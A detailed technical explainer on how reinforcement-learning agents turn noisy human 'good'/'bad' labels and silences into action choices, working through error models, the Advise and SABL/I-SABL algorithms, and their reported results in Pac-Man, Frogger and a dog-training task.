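Suppose a teacher is wrong about one action in ten and, independently, presses the wrong key one time in eight. A label is correct if the belief and the key press are both right or both wrong, so C = 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. After three good labels on the same action, the symmetric model gives a probability of 0.985 that the action is good. The correct probability is 0.90, because the three labels leave little doubt about what the teacher believes, and that belief is wrong one time in ten. After ten good labels, the symmetric model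 gives 0.999999, while the correct probability is still 0.90.

In Carragher and Hancock's data, repeated judgements by the same person were far from independent. If errors had been independent at the rates they measured, people would have judged a pair wrongly all three times in about 0.7 percent of cases, or about 1 percent after allowing for differences in skill between participants. The figure worked out from their results was about 6 percent. Combining one person's three answers raised accuracy from 81.8 to 84.0 percent, whereas combining answers from three different people raised it to 88.5 percent. Spreading the repeats over three weeks made little difference, which suggests that memory of earlier answers wasn't the main cause of the repeated errors.

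An agent with a fixed number of labels therefore does better to spread its questions over several teachers, though different people share some mistakes too. The 88.5 percent is still below the roughly 91 percent that three independent judgements would give. AI judges share even more of their mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

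Finally, using a single C for all states makes the agent too cautious where the teacher is reliable and too confident where the teacher often errs. Suppose a teacher is right 95 percent of the time in easy states and 65 percent of the time in hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and C is set to the average, 0.8. In an easy state, one "good" label should multiply the odds by 19, but the agent multiplies them by only 4. In a hard state, the right factor is about 1.9. Three more "good" labels than "bad" ones there justify 87 percent confidence, but the agent is 98.5 percent sure.

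### From one rate to a rate for every action

A more detailed error model can correct these faults, but it needs more informative data.

| Error model | Differences it can represent | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One rate | None | Labels on some actions with known answers, or repeated independent labels |
| Two rates | Leniency and strictness | Known good actions and known bad ones |
| A rate per teacher | Careful and careless teachers | The teacher's identity with each label, and actions that several teachers labelled |
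| A rate per input | Easy and hard cases | Several independent labels per input, or an assumption about where errors occur |

Going from one rate to two is the step that adds the least labeling. Measuring a C of 0.8 to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 250 labels on actions already known to be good or bad. For the lenient teacher, the same precision takes about 70 good actions to measure α and 370 bad ones to measure β. Bad actions become harder to find as the agent improves.

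Before adding the second rate, a researcher should check whether the teacher's silence explains the imbalance. Loftin and colleagues use one error rate for the teacher's judgement and separate probabilities of staying silent after an action that seems right or wrong. Suppose the teacher misjudges 10 percent of actions, whether good or bad, and stays silent after 10 percent of those that seem right and 90 percent of those that seem wrong. About 1 percent of the teacher's labels on good actions will be wrong, compared with half of the labels on bad actions. The teacher will seem very lenient, despite misjudging good and bad actions equally often.

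Giving each teacher a separate error rate matters most when teachers disagree. If a teacher with C = 0.9 calls an action good and one with C = 0.6 calls it bad, a pooled error rate makes the two labels cancel. With separate rates, the odds that the action is good are 9/1.5 = 6, a probability of 0.86. Erskine and colleagues extend Advise this way. Their method counts good and bad labels separately for each teacher and action, and estimates each teacher's C along with the best actions. It still gives each teacher only one rate instead of an α and a β, so it can't properly represent the lenient teacher.

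The most flexible model gives each input its own error rates, where an input is an action in a state or an answer to a prompt. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) contrasts this with the usual assumption that errors depend only on the true label. The difference can determine whether training works. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made a checker wrongly accept any answer containing a chosen word, and found that the initial overall error rate didn't predict how badly training would go.

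Such rates are hard to learn because you can't tell from a single label whether an action is a good one that people often misjudge or a bad one they usually judge correctly. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels per input are necessary and sufficient to determine that input's error rates. With two possible labels, "informative" means that α + β ≠ 1.

Two labels are too few to determine all the unknowns. Two teachers can produce four combinations of labels, whose frequencies give only three independent facts because they must add up to 1. There are five unknowns: the probability that the action is good, and an α and a β for each teacher. Three teachers can produce eight combinations, which give seven independent facts for seven unknowns. The teachers' errors must be independent, so three labels from one person won't do. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*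 (2023) says it is unclear whether results of this kind still hold when two annotators have the same error rates.

Even then, the proof only shows what the agent could infer if it knew how often each combination of labels occurs. Three labels on one action give it a single combination, such as good, good, bad, which isn't enough to estimate those frequencies. In practice, the agent has to pool actions it considers similar or assume something about where errors fall.

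Kim and colleagues vary the error rate by movement in a second kind of simulated teacher. The program scores each stretch of robot movement and compares the score with a threshold for "good". The label is close to random near the threshold and almost always right far from it. One extra number sets how sharply the error rate falls with distance from the threshold. This method works in a simulation because the program already has the scores, but with a human teacher, those scores are what the agent is trying to learn.

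## Turning labels into action probabilities

With an error model, an agent can use the labels to calculate how likely each action is to be good. In most games, the reward also provides evidence about which action to choose. Advise, which Griffith and colleagues built on the symmetric error model, combines evidence from the labels and the reward to choose an action. It applies each label to the action just taken.

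### From counts to a move

Suppose a wall blocks the way down, so Pac-Man can only go left, up or right. The agent's reward policy, which it learned from playing the game, gives these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being the best one. The teacher has labelled left bad once and up good twice, and has never labelled right. The teacher's consistency is 0.8.

1. The agent subtracts bad labels from good ones for each action, which gives label balances of −1, +2 and 0.
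2. It gives each action the weight (C/(1 − C))^Δ. At C = 0.8 the ratio is 4, so the weights are 0.25, 16 and 1. Dividing them by their sum gives the feedback policy, which is 0.01, 0.93 and 0.06.
3. It multiplies the feedback policy by the reward policy, action by action.
4. It normalises the products, meaning that it divides them by their sum so that they add up to 1. The result is 0.02, 0.94 and 0.04.
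5. It draws a move at random with these probabilities.

| | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label balance | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Reward policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Feedback policy, C = 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Final probabilities, C = 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Feedback policy, C = 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Final probabilities, C = 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Three labels from a fairly careful teacher are enough to overturn the Pac-Man agent's preference for going left. If the teacher's consistency is only 0.6, going up is still the most likely action after the same labels, but the agent goes left more than a quarter of the time.

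Ordinary Q-learning doesn't produce the reward policy in step 3, because it stores a single Q-value for each action and doesn't record how uncertain that value is. Griffith and colleagues used a Bayesian version that stores a bell curve for each Q-value, which starts wide and narrows as the agent gains experience. The agent draws one value from each curve, notes which action has the highest value, and repeats this many times. If left has the highest value in half of the rounds, its probability is 0.5.

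Early in training, the curves overlap so much that the reward policy is nearly uniform, so the labels determine the choice of action. As the curves narrow, the reward policy gains influence without anyone having to set a schedule. One reviewer of the paper objected that multiplying the policies gives both sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that the probabilities already account for reliability. When C is near 0.5, the feedback policy is nearly uniform, so the product is almost the same as the reward policy.

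That reply holds only if both policies represent their uncertainty accurately, and Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too soon. If it puts an action's probability at 0.001, the action needs five more good labels than bad at C = 0.8 to get back to even odds. If the action never has the highest value in any draw, its estimated probability is zero, and no number of good labels can raise it. To address this, Griffith and colleagues added a parameter that makes the agent explore for longer, and they tuned it by hand for each game.

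### Deriving the weights

The weights in step 2 follow from the assumption that exactly one action in each state is right. In the example, any of the three actions could be the right one, and the agent can calculate how probable the teacher's three labels are in each case.

- If left is right, the "bad" on left was a mistake, and so were both "good" labels on up. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.
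- If up is right, all three labels were correct, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.
- If right is right, the "bad" on left was correct and both labels on up were mistakes, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032.

These numbers are in the ratio 0.25 to 16 to 1, the same as the weights.

A comparison with an imaginary case in which no action is right shows why this always works. In that case every "good" label is a mistake and every "bad" label is correct. If action a is right instead, only the probabilities of a's own labels change. Each "good" label on a goes from probability 1 − C to C, which multiplies the probability of the whole set of labels by C/(1 − C), and each "bad" label on a multiplies it by the inverse. Together, a's labels multiply it by (C/(1 − C))^Δ, where Δ is a's label balance. The probability of the labels in the imaginary case is the same whichever action is being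 considered, so it cancels when the agent normalises.

Multiplying by the reward policy completes Bayes' rule, with the reward policy as the agent's belief before it sees the labels. The result is exact if the labels and rewards are independent once we know which action is right. A teacher who judges moves by watching the score would break that condition, and the agent would count the same evidence twice.

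The formula appears in print in two forms. Griffith and colleagues wrote the feedback policy in 2013 as

π_F(s, a) = C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over all other actions j),

while Erskine and colleagues wrote it in 2025 as

π_F(a | s) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(−Δ(s,a)).

The 2013 and 2025 formulas are equivalent, although the 2013 version uses the labels on every action in the state and the 2025 version uses only those on a. Let T be the sum of all the balances in the state. The exponent of (1 − C) in the 2013 formula is then T − Δ(s,a), so the formula equals (1 − C)^T × (C/(1 − C))^Δ(s,a). The factor (1 − C)^T is the same for every action, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, leaving the 2025 formula.

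In the example, T is 1 and the 2013 formula gives 0.05, 3.2 and 0.2, which are the weights from step 2 multiplied by 0.2. Griffith and colleagues call the result a probability, but 3.2 is greater than 1, so the agent has to normalise the values first.

### When several actions are right

If only one action can be correct, praise for one lowers the probability of the others. In the example, going right has no labels, but its probability falls from 0.2 to 0.04 because the teacher praised going up.

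A reviewer thought the assumption that people know only one right action was too strong. Griffith and colleagues answered that it lets an agent learn more from each label. They also expected that a person would choose one action far more often than the others, even when several were right. The interviews by Sahni and colleagues only partly support this, because several of their students had no preference even when one route was risky.

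Alternatively, the agent can judge each action without considering the labels on the others. It uses the formula from the symmetric error model, C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), to get the probability that each action is good. It then multiplies these probabilities by the reward policy and normalises as before. Cederborg and colleagues used this variant when they tested the method with human teachers.

| | Left | Up | Right |
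|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if one action is right, C = 0.8 | 0.25 | 16 | 1 |
| Final probabilities | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Weight if each action is judged separately, C = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Final probabilities | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

With the same labels and the same C, the action "up" gets a probability of 0.94 under one rule and 0.59 under the separate rule. They differ because the separate rule uses probabilities as weights, and a probability can't exceed 1. An action without labels has a weight of 0.5, so praise can at most double an action's weight relative to an unlabelled one. If the teacher praised "up" a thousand more times and labelled nothing else, its final probability would rise only from 0.59 to 0.60.

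Blame can lower an action's weight as close to zero as the labels justify, whereas praise can raise it only so far. An agent that judges actions separately therefore settles on one mostly by eliminating the others. Griffith and colleagues wrote in their reply to the reviewer that a single right action takes longer to stand out under this rule. If a teacher only praises, as many of the dog trainers in Loftin and colleagues' study did, labels alone would never make the right action stand out.

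The separate rule does better when two moves are right. If the reward policy gives three moves equal probability and their balances are +3, +2 and 0, the one-right-action rule at C = 0.8 gives probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. One extra label makes Pac-Man four times as likely to choose the first move as the second. The separate rule gives 0.41, 0.39 and 0.21, so the two good moves are almost equally likely, but Pac-Man also tries the unlabelled move about a fifth of the time.

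Neither rule helps if the teacher recognises only one solution. Cederborg and colleagues built a simulated teacher from a single winning policy and found that it labelled other winning moves bad. The agent then receives the wrong label every time it plays one of those moves.

Griffith and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by changing the games. Wherever a state had several best actions, they subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one, which made the assumption of a single right action true.

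### Three rivals that turn labels into numbers

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods from earlier work by Knox and Stone that convert labels into numbers on the same scale as the reward. In all three, a "good" label is worth r points and a "bad" label −r. For each state and action, a table H stores these points, and a number B sets how much influence they have. B rises by 1 when a label arrives for that state and action, and falls by 0.001 at every other time step.

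- Reward shaping adds B × H to the reward, so the labels change the Q-values that the agent learns.
- Action biasing leaves the reward alone and adds B × H to the Q-value only when the agent chooses a move.
- Control sharing follows the labels outright with probability B (or always, if B exceeds 1), taking the action with the highest H. Otherwise it follows the reward policy.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) had already found that results depend on where the learning algorithm uses the labels. Their agent first learned to predict a trainer's button presses, then used those predictions while learning from reward. They tested it in Mountain Car and in a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Action biasing and control sharing beat reward shaping in both tasks. In the pole-balancing task, reward shaping made no significant difference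 even at its best setting.

Their explanation is that reward shaping, which people use to guide exploration, does so only indirectly, by distorting the reward the agent learns from. The other two guide the agent's choices and let it learn accurate Q-values. Advise does the same, so the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as policy guidance rather than added reward.

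Advise is closer to action biasing than the formulas suggest. Many agents choose actions with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Multiplying that probability by (C/(1 − C))^Δ is the same as adding

τ × Δ × ln(C/(1 − C))

to the Q-value when choosing. Advise then amounts to action biasing with a bonus that depends on C and on the number of net labels, and that doesn't fade with time. Erskine and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 in Pac-Man. At that setting, each net "good" label is worth 2.1 points if C is 0.8 and 0.3 points if C is 0.55.

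In Griffith and colleagues' version of action biasing, by contrast, the first label was worth 100 points however reliable the teacher was. In the earlier example, the direct route to the pellet has a Q-value of 503 and the detour 491. One mistaken "good" on the detour would send Pac-Man that way for about 880 steps, until B had fallen enough to bring the bonus below 12 points. An agent using Advise with a temperature of 1.5 and C = 0.8 would need six net "good" labels on the detour before preferring it, assuming it had already learned the correct Q-values.

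### Results in Pac-Man and Frogger

The second game in the 2013 experiments was Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road. The board was a four-by-four grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The frog earned 500 points for crossing safely, lost 500 for hitting a car or landing in the water, and lost 1 for each time step. It could move in four directions or stay where it was.

A person marked the best action in every state, and a program used these marks to simulate a teacher. The program labelled each action with an adjustable probability L, and its labels had an adjustable consistency C. Griffith and colleagues measured total reward over 300 games as a share of the maximum possible, relative to the same agent without labels. A score of 0 means the labels made no difference, and a negative score means they reduced the reward.

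| Game | L | C | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Frogger | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Pac-Man | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Frogger | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pac-Man | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| Frogger | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
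| Pac-Man | 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| Frogger | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

Two pairs of L and C values are swapped in the headings of the original paper's results table. The text attributes the −2.87 to low consistency, but the heading above that number lists C as 1.0.

Advise had the best score in six of the eight cases. It clearly lost only in Pac-Man at L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, where it scored 0.13, compared with 0.25 for action biasing and 0.17 for reward shaping. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing gives labels too much weight, but that labels were frequent enough in this case for the extra weight to steer Pac-Man towards the goal instead of into loops. Action biasing also scored higher in Frogger at L = 1.0 and C = 0.55, by 0.05 to 0.02, but the gap was smaller than the standard deviation of either score.

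At C = 0.55, Advise avoided harm but gained almost nothing from the labels, which is about right for a teacher who does little better than guess. Control sharing did worst because a single label raises B to 1, so the agent at first follows that label completely, whether or not it is correct. It was the weakest method in all eight cases, although Knox and Stone had found it as good as action biasing. In their experiments, its influence shrank after every game by a factor fixed in advance, and they reported the setting that worked best in each task.

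Advise had an important advantage in the comparison. It received the true value of C in every case, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the rivals for perfect labels and kept those settings when the labels got worse. They argue that knowing C wouldn't have made it clear how to set r or the two constants that control B. But their follow-up shows that the right r depends on C. In Pac-Man, action biasing with r = 1,000 beat the agent without labels at L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, and fell far below it at L = 1.0 and C = 0.55. In the second case, the best r they tried was zero, which means ignoring the teacher. Someone who knew that C was 0.55 could have chosen a small r and avoided most of the damage.

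The simulated teacher also met every assumption behind Advise. Its errors were independent and equally common for good and bad actions, its labels were never late, and it counted only one action as right in each state. The experiments therefore show how well the method works when its error model is correct. They also didn't test very sparse labels. The lowest L in the published comparison is 10 percent, although a reviewer asked for tests below 1 percent, which would be closer to how rarely chat users react to a message.

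### A larger board

Griffith and colleagues then enlarged Frogger to six by six cells with four cars, and kept every setting from the small game. This version was too large to label by hand, so they trained an agent from reward 500 times, for 50,000 games each time. In each of the 33,360 states the agent had encountered, they treated the action with the highest Q-value as the right one. The teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80 percent of the time.

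Advise again learned faster than the agent without labels. The three other methods did no better than that agent, because in them a label stops having any effect after 1,000 steps without another one. By then an agent in the small game has learned a good deal from reward, but in the large game it may not have returned to the labeled state.

Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that the rival methods could do as well as before with new constants for the larger game. Advise has an advantage here because C describes the teacher, so it stays the same when the board grows. But Advise still keeps separate counts for every state, and a "good" in one state has no effect on a nearly identical one. This limits it to games with a manageable number of states, so later methods replace the counts with neural networks.

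### Guessing C wrongly

Outside a simulation, nobody knows C exactly. To see how much this matters, Griffith and colleagues kept the teacher at L = 0.5 and C = 0.8 and had the agent assume a C of 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0. In both games, the agent learned hardly faster with an assumed C of 0.55 than it did without labels. With 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value of 0.8.

Griffith and colleagues concluded that one should use the closest overestimate of C. The wording comes from a reviewer, who had suggested it was "probably best" to "err upward". In a shorter version of the paper, Griffith and colleagues were more cautious about the same experiment, writing that overestimates had "slightly boosted" learning and advising a value as close to the true one as possible.

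An agent with the wrong C behaves as if it had received a different number of labels. Assuming 0.55 when the truth is 0.8 makes each net label count for about a seventh of what it should, which explains why the labels had so little effect. Assuming 0.9 instead of 0.8 makes each count for 1.6 labels. An overestimate of the same size is more serious near 0.5, where assuming 0.65 when the truth is 0.55 makes each net label count for three. Overestimating C is therefore fairly safe with a good teacher but much less safe with a poor one, and poor teachers are the most likely to be overrated.

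Overestimating C probably helps, even though the correct C gives the correct probabilities, because Advise draws its moves at random from those probabilities. Suppose four moves start out equally likely and one gets a "good" label from a teacher with C = 0.8. That move is now right with probability 4/7, so an agent that always took it would be right 57 percent of the time. An agent that draws at random from the correct probabilities is right only 39 percent of the time, because it often picks one of the less likely moves. If it assumes a C of 0.95, it picks the labelled move more often and is right 51 percent of the time. The same effect would explain why action biasing, which also gives labels too much weight, beat Advise in Pac-Man with this teacher.

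An agent that assumes too high a value of C can give up on a good move too early. If the teacher mistakenly labels the best of four moves bad, an agent that assumes C = 0.8 will still try it about once in 13 visits to that state. An agent that assumes 0.99 will try it about once in 300, until labels against the other moves raise its probability again. When labels are very infrequent, this can take a very long time, and Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can then lead to a worse policy. If the agent assumes C is exactly 1, the ratio C/(1 − C) becomes infinite and a single net "bad" label rules a move out permanently.

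An agent that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher performed badly in two later experiments in the small Pac-Man game. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, used a teacher who labelled only 20 percent of actions and reported a "severe impact" when the assumed value was wrong. Erskine and colleagues tried true values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and found that the agent performed poorly whenever the assumed and true values differed. The results for 0.4 and 0.2 don't show what happens when the assumed value is slightly too high, because those teachers are usually wrong and an agent that assumes 0.8 takes every label as evidence in the wrong direction. The result for 0.6 is more relevant, because that teacher is still right more often than not.

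The advice to err high is therefore based on one teacher with C = 0.8, frequent labels, and games whose reward could correct any mistakes. Even under those conditions, an agent could probably get the same benefit more safely by keeping its best estimate of C and choosing the most probable move more often. Its probabilities would then stay accurate, which matters if it also uses them for other purposes, such as deciding which moves to ask the teacher about.

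## Interpreting the absence of a label

Advise learns from the teacher only when the teacher presses a button, so it misses the information in the silences of teachers like the reward-focused dog trainers in Loftin and colleagues' work. Silence is also common. Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man teachers gave no label after 30 percent of moves.

### The probability of silence

Loftin and colleagues model the teacher's response in two steps. The teacher first judges whether the action was right, with error rate ε. If it seemed right, the teacher stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise presses "good". If it seemed wrong, the teacher stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise presses "bad".

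| Response | Probability after a right action | Probability after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Good | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Bad | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

The probability of silence has two terms because silence can arise in two ways. After a correct action, the teacher either recognised it as correct and didn't praise it, or misjudged it as wrong and didn't punish it.

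A teacher who mostly rewards might have ε = 0.1, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. This teacher stays silent with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a right action and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 after a wrong one.

| Response | After a right action | After a wrong action | Effect on the odds that the action is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.81 | 0.09 | multiplied by 9 |
| Bad | 0.01 | 0.09 | divided by 9 |
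| Silence | 0.18 | 0.82 | divided by 4.6 |

One silence is weaker evidence against a move than one "bad" label, but two silences divide the odds that the move is right by about 21. Silences are also much more common than "bad" labels. This teacher labels only 9 percent of wrong moves "bad", so nearly all the evidence against a wrong move comes from silence.

Each "good" multiplies the odds that an action is correct by (1 − ε)/ε, and each "bad" multiplies them by the inverse, whatever μ+ and μ− are. The teacher's strategy therefore affects only the meaning of silence. This also explains the teacher who seemed very lenient under the two-rate model because half of their labels on wrong actions were "good". An agent that looked only at labelled actions would multiply the odds by only about 2 for each "good". The fact that the teacher responded at all contributes another factor of 4.6, which brings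 the total to 9.

If μ+ = μ−, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it carries no information, however often it occurs. Otherwise, the strength of silence as evidence depends on ε and the ratio of μ+ to μ−, but not on how large μ+ and μ− are. A balanced teacher who stays silent after 5 percent of moves that seem right and 45 percent of those that seem wrong has the same ratio as the teacher above, so each silence again divides the odds that the action was right by 4.6.

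In the extreme case, a teacher praises everything that seems right and never punishes (μ+ = 0, μ− = 1), so silence is exactly as strong evidence against an action as a "bad" label. The teacher's mistakes weaken the evidence from silence. With ε = 0.3 and the original μ+ and μ−, a silence divides the odds that the action is right by only 1.9.

### Learning when the strategy is known

SABL, short for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, is the algorithm Loftin and colleagues built for a teacher whose ε, μ+ and μ− the agent knows. In the dog task, it treats each of the 12 rat positions separately:

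1. It starts by giving each of the four edges a probability of 0.25 of being the right one.
2. When a rat appears, it sends the dog to the most probable edge.
3. It records the teacher's response. If the teacher pressed several times, only the last press counts, so a teacher can correct a slip.
4. It multiplies each edge's probability by the probability of that response if that edge were right.
5. It normalises the results.

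With labels alone, this gives the same weights as Advise when Advise assumes that only one action is right. SABL adds a factor for each time the teacher gives no label. It also always takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, and it doesn't learn from any reward besides the teacher's responses.

Suppose the dog runs left, which is wrong, and the mostly rewarding teacher gives no feedback. If SABL assumes the correct strategy, the probability that left is correct falls from 0.25 to 0.07, and the dog tries another edge the next time a rat appears in the same place. If SABL assumes that μ+ and μ− are equal, the probabilities don't change.

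If the agent assumes a teacher who mostly punishes (μ+ = 0.9, μ− = 0.1), it takes the silence as approval, and its probability that left is correct rises to 0.60. The dog goes left again, and after a second silence the probability is 0.87. An occasional "bad" label would lower the probability, but after a wrong move this teacher is silent nine times as often as they punish. The agent can therefore become confident that the first wrong move it tried is correct.

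### Inferring the strategy

A teacher's strategy is rarely known in advance. I-SABL (the "I" stands for "inferring") estimates it during training, but ε is still set beforehand.

Suppose the agent has already learned from labels which edge is right for a few rat positions. It can then count how often the teacher was silent after right and wrong moves at those positions. If the teacher was silent after two of ten right moves and eight of ten wrong ones, silence is probably evidence against a move at other positions too. This inference assumes that the teacher uses one strategy for the whole task.

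The agent needs to know the right actions to infer the teacher's strategy, and vice versa. I-SABL handles this with expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating two unknowns. It starts with a random guess at the right action for every position. It treats that guess as true and calculates how well every possible pair of μ+ and μ− explains the teacher's responses so far, and from this how much a silence should count. It uses that weight to choose a new best action for every position, and repeats these steps until its choices stop changing.

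For each position, the new choice is the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = w_label × (good labels − bad labels) + w_silence × (silences)

All three counts refer to action a at that position. Loftin and colleagues write α and β for the two weights, which have nothing to do with the false-bad and false-good rates. Dividing both by a common factor, which doesn't change the ranking, gives

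w_label = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

w_silence = the average of ln(((1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−)/(εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−)).

The average runs over all values of μ+ and μ− from 0 to 1, with more weight on pairs that explain the responses better. Before any responses arrive, every pair has equal weight. The pairs that make silence a good sign then cancel out those that make it a bad one, so w_silence is 0 and silence has no effect. If the responses are strong evidence that the teacher uses the mostly rewarding strategy, w_silence approaches ln(0.18/0.82), or about −1.5. Since w_label is 2.2 at ε = 0.1, each silence then counts for about 70 percent of a "bad" label.

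### Results with volunteers

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms in the two volunteer studies with the dog and the rats. The first study compared SABL with two methods that score a "good" as +1 and a "bad" as −1, then take the action with the highest average score. M−0 ignores moves that received no label, while M+0 counts each of them as 0.

In *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014), Loftin, Peng and colleagues explain why 0 is an awkward value for silence. Because 0 is better than −1, the agent might keep choosing the action, but because it is worse than +1, the agent might look for a better one. With M+0, the estimated value of a correct action also drifts back towards 0 once the teacher stops praising it.

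The dog learned the right edge for all 12 positions in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, compared with 17 percent with M−0 and 19 percent with M+0. SABL also needed significantly fewer moves to get 75 and 100 percent of the positions right.

SABL ran with μ+ = μ−, which made it ignore silence, so this result isn't evidence for interpreting silence. SABL's lead over M−0 must come from how the two handle labels. With one press per move, they would mostly choose the same action, since both favour actions with more good labels than bad ones. They differ when a teacher presses more than once for a move. If someone presses "good" by mistake and then "bad", SABL records "bad", while M−0 adds the two and records 0. This difference may explain much of the gap, but Loftin and colleagues didn't test it separately.

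The second study did test the use of silence, by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned all 12 positions in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent. The two were about equally fast at learning up to 75 percent of the positions, and I-SABL was faster only after that. This would be expected if I-SABL first needs labels to work out the trainer's strategy.

SABL's success rate fell from 53 percent in the first study to 23 percent in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the second study's larger share of people with dog-training experience, who tend to withhold punishment and so give SABL fewer labels. I-SABL's 50 percent in the second study therefore can't be compared with SABL's 53 percent in the first, and nobody knows how M−0 and M+0 would have done with the second group.

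### Volunteers who never finished

In the first study in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), 55 of 126 volunteers never completed a session, and only 51 completed two or more. In the second, 17 of 43 never completed a session, and only 18 completed two or more. Each session used a different algorithm, in random order, so the algorithms can be compared within the same person only for volunteers who completed at least two sessions.

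Volunteers were told to end a session once the dog had learned the task or seemed unable to learn more, so anyone who closed the page in frustration left no result. If the weaker methods drove more people away, the published percentages overstate how well those methods did, and the real gap between methods is larger. If people left for unrelated reasons, the published gap is about right, though it describes only the more patient volunteers. Loftin and colleagues don't break down the unfinished sessions by algorithm, so readers can't tell which happened.

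The success rates also depend on when people chose to stop. A volunteer who was satisfied with 11 of the 12 positions counts as a failure, even if the dog would have learned the last one a minute later.

The number of moves needed to learn all 12 positions has a different bias. It can be measured only in successful sessions, so the average for M−0 covers only its best 17 percent of sessions and probably makes M−0 look faster than it was.

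### Results with simulated teachers

Simulated teachers don't drop out, and experimenters know their strategy exactly. Loftin and colleagues first used tasks like the dog's, with 2 to 20 situations and 2 to 4 actions. The teachers had an error rate of 0.2, which was given to the agent. I-SABL outperformed SABL by more as μ+ and μ− moved apart. When they were equal, I-SABL did about as well as SABL, so inferring the strategy did little harm to its performance.

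The next experiment used a 15 by 15 grid. The agent had to work out which of 48 cells was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle, if any, to avoid. This makes 48 × 4 = 192 possible tasks, each with its own best policy. Here, a response to one step is evidence about the whole task, whereas in the dog task it concerned a single rat position. Three strategies were possible, with μ+ and μ− set to 0.1 or 0.9, and the error rate was 0.05. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent considered the correct policy the most likely one.

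| Algorithm | Balanced teacher | Mostly rewarding teacher | Mostly punishing teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assuming mostly rewarding | 67 | 65 | usually failed |
| SABL, assuming mostly punishing | 66 | usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time with the two one-sided teachers. When the agent assumed the opposite of the teacher's strategy, it failed to find the policy in most runs. Ignoring silence is safer if the strategy is unknown and the agent can't infer it.

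I-SABL needed the fewest labels from the mostly punishing teacher, about 15, compared with 54 from the mostly rewarding one. As the agent improves, a punishing teacher gives fewer labels, and the agent can interpret the absence of a label as confirmation that its action was correct.

These figures are close to a best case because the teachers followed the model exactly, never changed strategy, and used one of the three strategies I-SABL considered.

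### Other reasons for silence

Real teachers also stay silent because they are unsure, or because an action was neither good nor bad. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) criticises I-SABL for allowing only one right action and treating all others as equally wrong. In its model, praise becomes less likely and blame more likely as an action gets further from the teacher's preferred action, and the remaining probability is assigned to silence.

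The method was tested with 40 students and a lamp with ten brightness levels. It found the preferred level in 6.0 steps on average, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL. But it had an advantage because it used the similarity between neighbouring levels, which I-SABL doesn't. Students also had to press a "No Feedback" button to withhold a label, so none of the missing labels came from a student looking away.

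He et al. intend silence to cover actions that are "not bad" but not good either. But in their formula, the probability of silence either rises steadily or falls steadily with distance from the favourite action, so it can never be highest for middling actions.

A teacher may also be responding to more than the last action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and could take over the controls whenever they wanted. The robot's individual actions were about equally good whether or not people took over. People took over after the robot had gone a while without making progress. Taking over is more work than pressing a button, so labels may follow a different pattern. If they follow the same one, silence after a single step is weak evidence about that step, and an agent should interpret silence over a longer series of steps.

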